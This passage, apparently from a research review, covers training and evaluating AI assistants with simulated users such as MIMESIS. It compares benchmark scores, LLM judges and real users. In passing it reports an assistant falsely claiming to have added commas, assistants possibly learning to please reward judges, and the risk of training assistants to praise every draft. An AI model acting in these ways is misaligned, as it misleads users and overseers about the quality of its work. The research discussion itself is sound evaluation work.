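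Phan and colleagues tested MIMESIS by training one assistant with it as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, using the same training method. They scored both assistants on eight kinds of task, with nine other models playing the user. The assistant trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1, compared with about 18.5 for the untrained assistant. The MIMESIS-trained assistant scored higher than the GPT-5.5-trained one with all nine user models.

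The gain varied by task. In FunctionGym, one of the eight exercises, the average rose from 6.3 to 20.5. In the customer-service exercise, it rose only from 14.1 to 15.6. There, the assistant trained with MIMESIS did better with five of the nine simulated users, equally well with two and worse with two. The paper's evidence for a gain in customer service is therefore much weaker than its evidence for a gain overall.

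Another method also used the simulator's private thoughts. After each reply, a coaching model read the simulated user's thought and next message, then wrote a note on how the assistant could have done better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the assistant's reply that looked better given the note. This raised the average to 31.1. MIMESIS generated these thoughts, so the gain shows that they were useful as feedback but doesn't show that real users would have had them.

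### When usefulness and resemblance diverge

Judging simulated users by how well they help train an assistant is appealing because it ignores differences that don't matter, but the result depends on who judges the trained assistant. Nobody has reported how people respond to the assistants trained with MIMESIS, and agreement among simulated users is weaker evidence than it seems.

When Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with the fine-tuned simulated user, LLM judges gave the assistant trained with the basic prompted user 72.9 out of 100 and the untrained one 60.9. Real users had no preference between the two. The same judges had supplied the rewards in training, so the assistant may have learned to produce what they score highly. The real users were also doing different tasks, but the loss of a 12-point lead is still a good reason to test assistants with real users as well as simulated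 ones.

Even human preference is an incomplete measure, because a simulated user that trained an assistant to praise every draft could score well on a test like the writing study.

A less realistic simulated user can sometimes provide better training feedback. In a conversation used to evaluate MIMESIS, an assistant told an English learner that it had added missing commas, but its corrected sentences did not contain them. The real user thanked it and carried on. MIMESIS did much the same when simulating the user, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all pointed out mistakes in the explanation. MIMESIS was the most faithful to the real user, but if the simulated user's reaction supplied the reward, MIMESIS would reward the assistant for a confident but wrong correction, whereas the other three would expose the error. If a separate judge checked the facts, training could use the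 realistic user without relying on its reaction to decide whether the answer was correct.

An assistant may become more robust by practising with simulated customers who change their minds far more often than real shoppers do, but its success rate with them would be a poor guide to how it performs with ordinary shoppers. Estimating that performance requires a realistic mix of customers, and matching the human success rate doesn't guarantee one. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the assistant's success rates were as close to those with human customers as the rates for separate groups of people were to each other, yet Claude's behaviour was among the least human of the 31 models.

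Zhou and colleagues recommend testing assistants on the full set of tasks with simulated customers, and on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The developer can then check whether both tests rank the assistants in the same order. If they do, a simulation that adds ten points to every assistant's score can still be used to choose between assistants, but not to promise customers a success rate.
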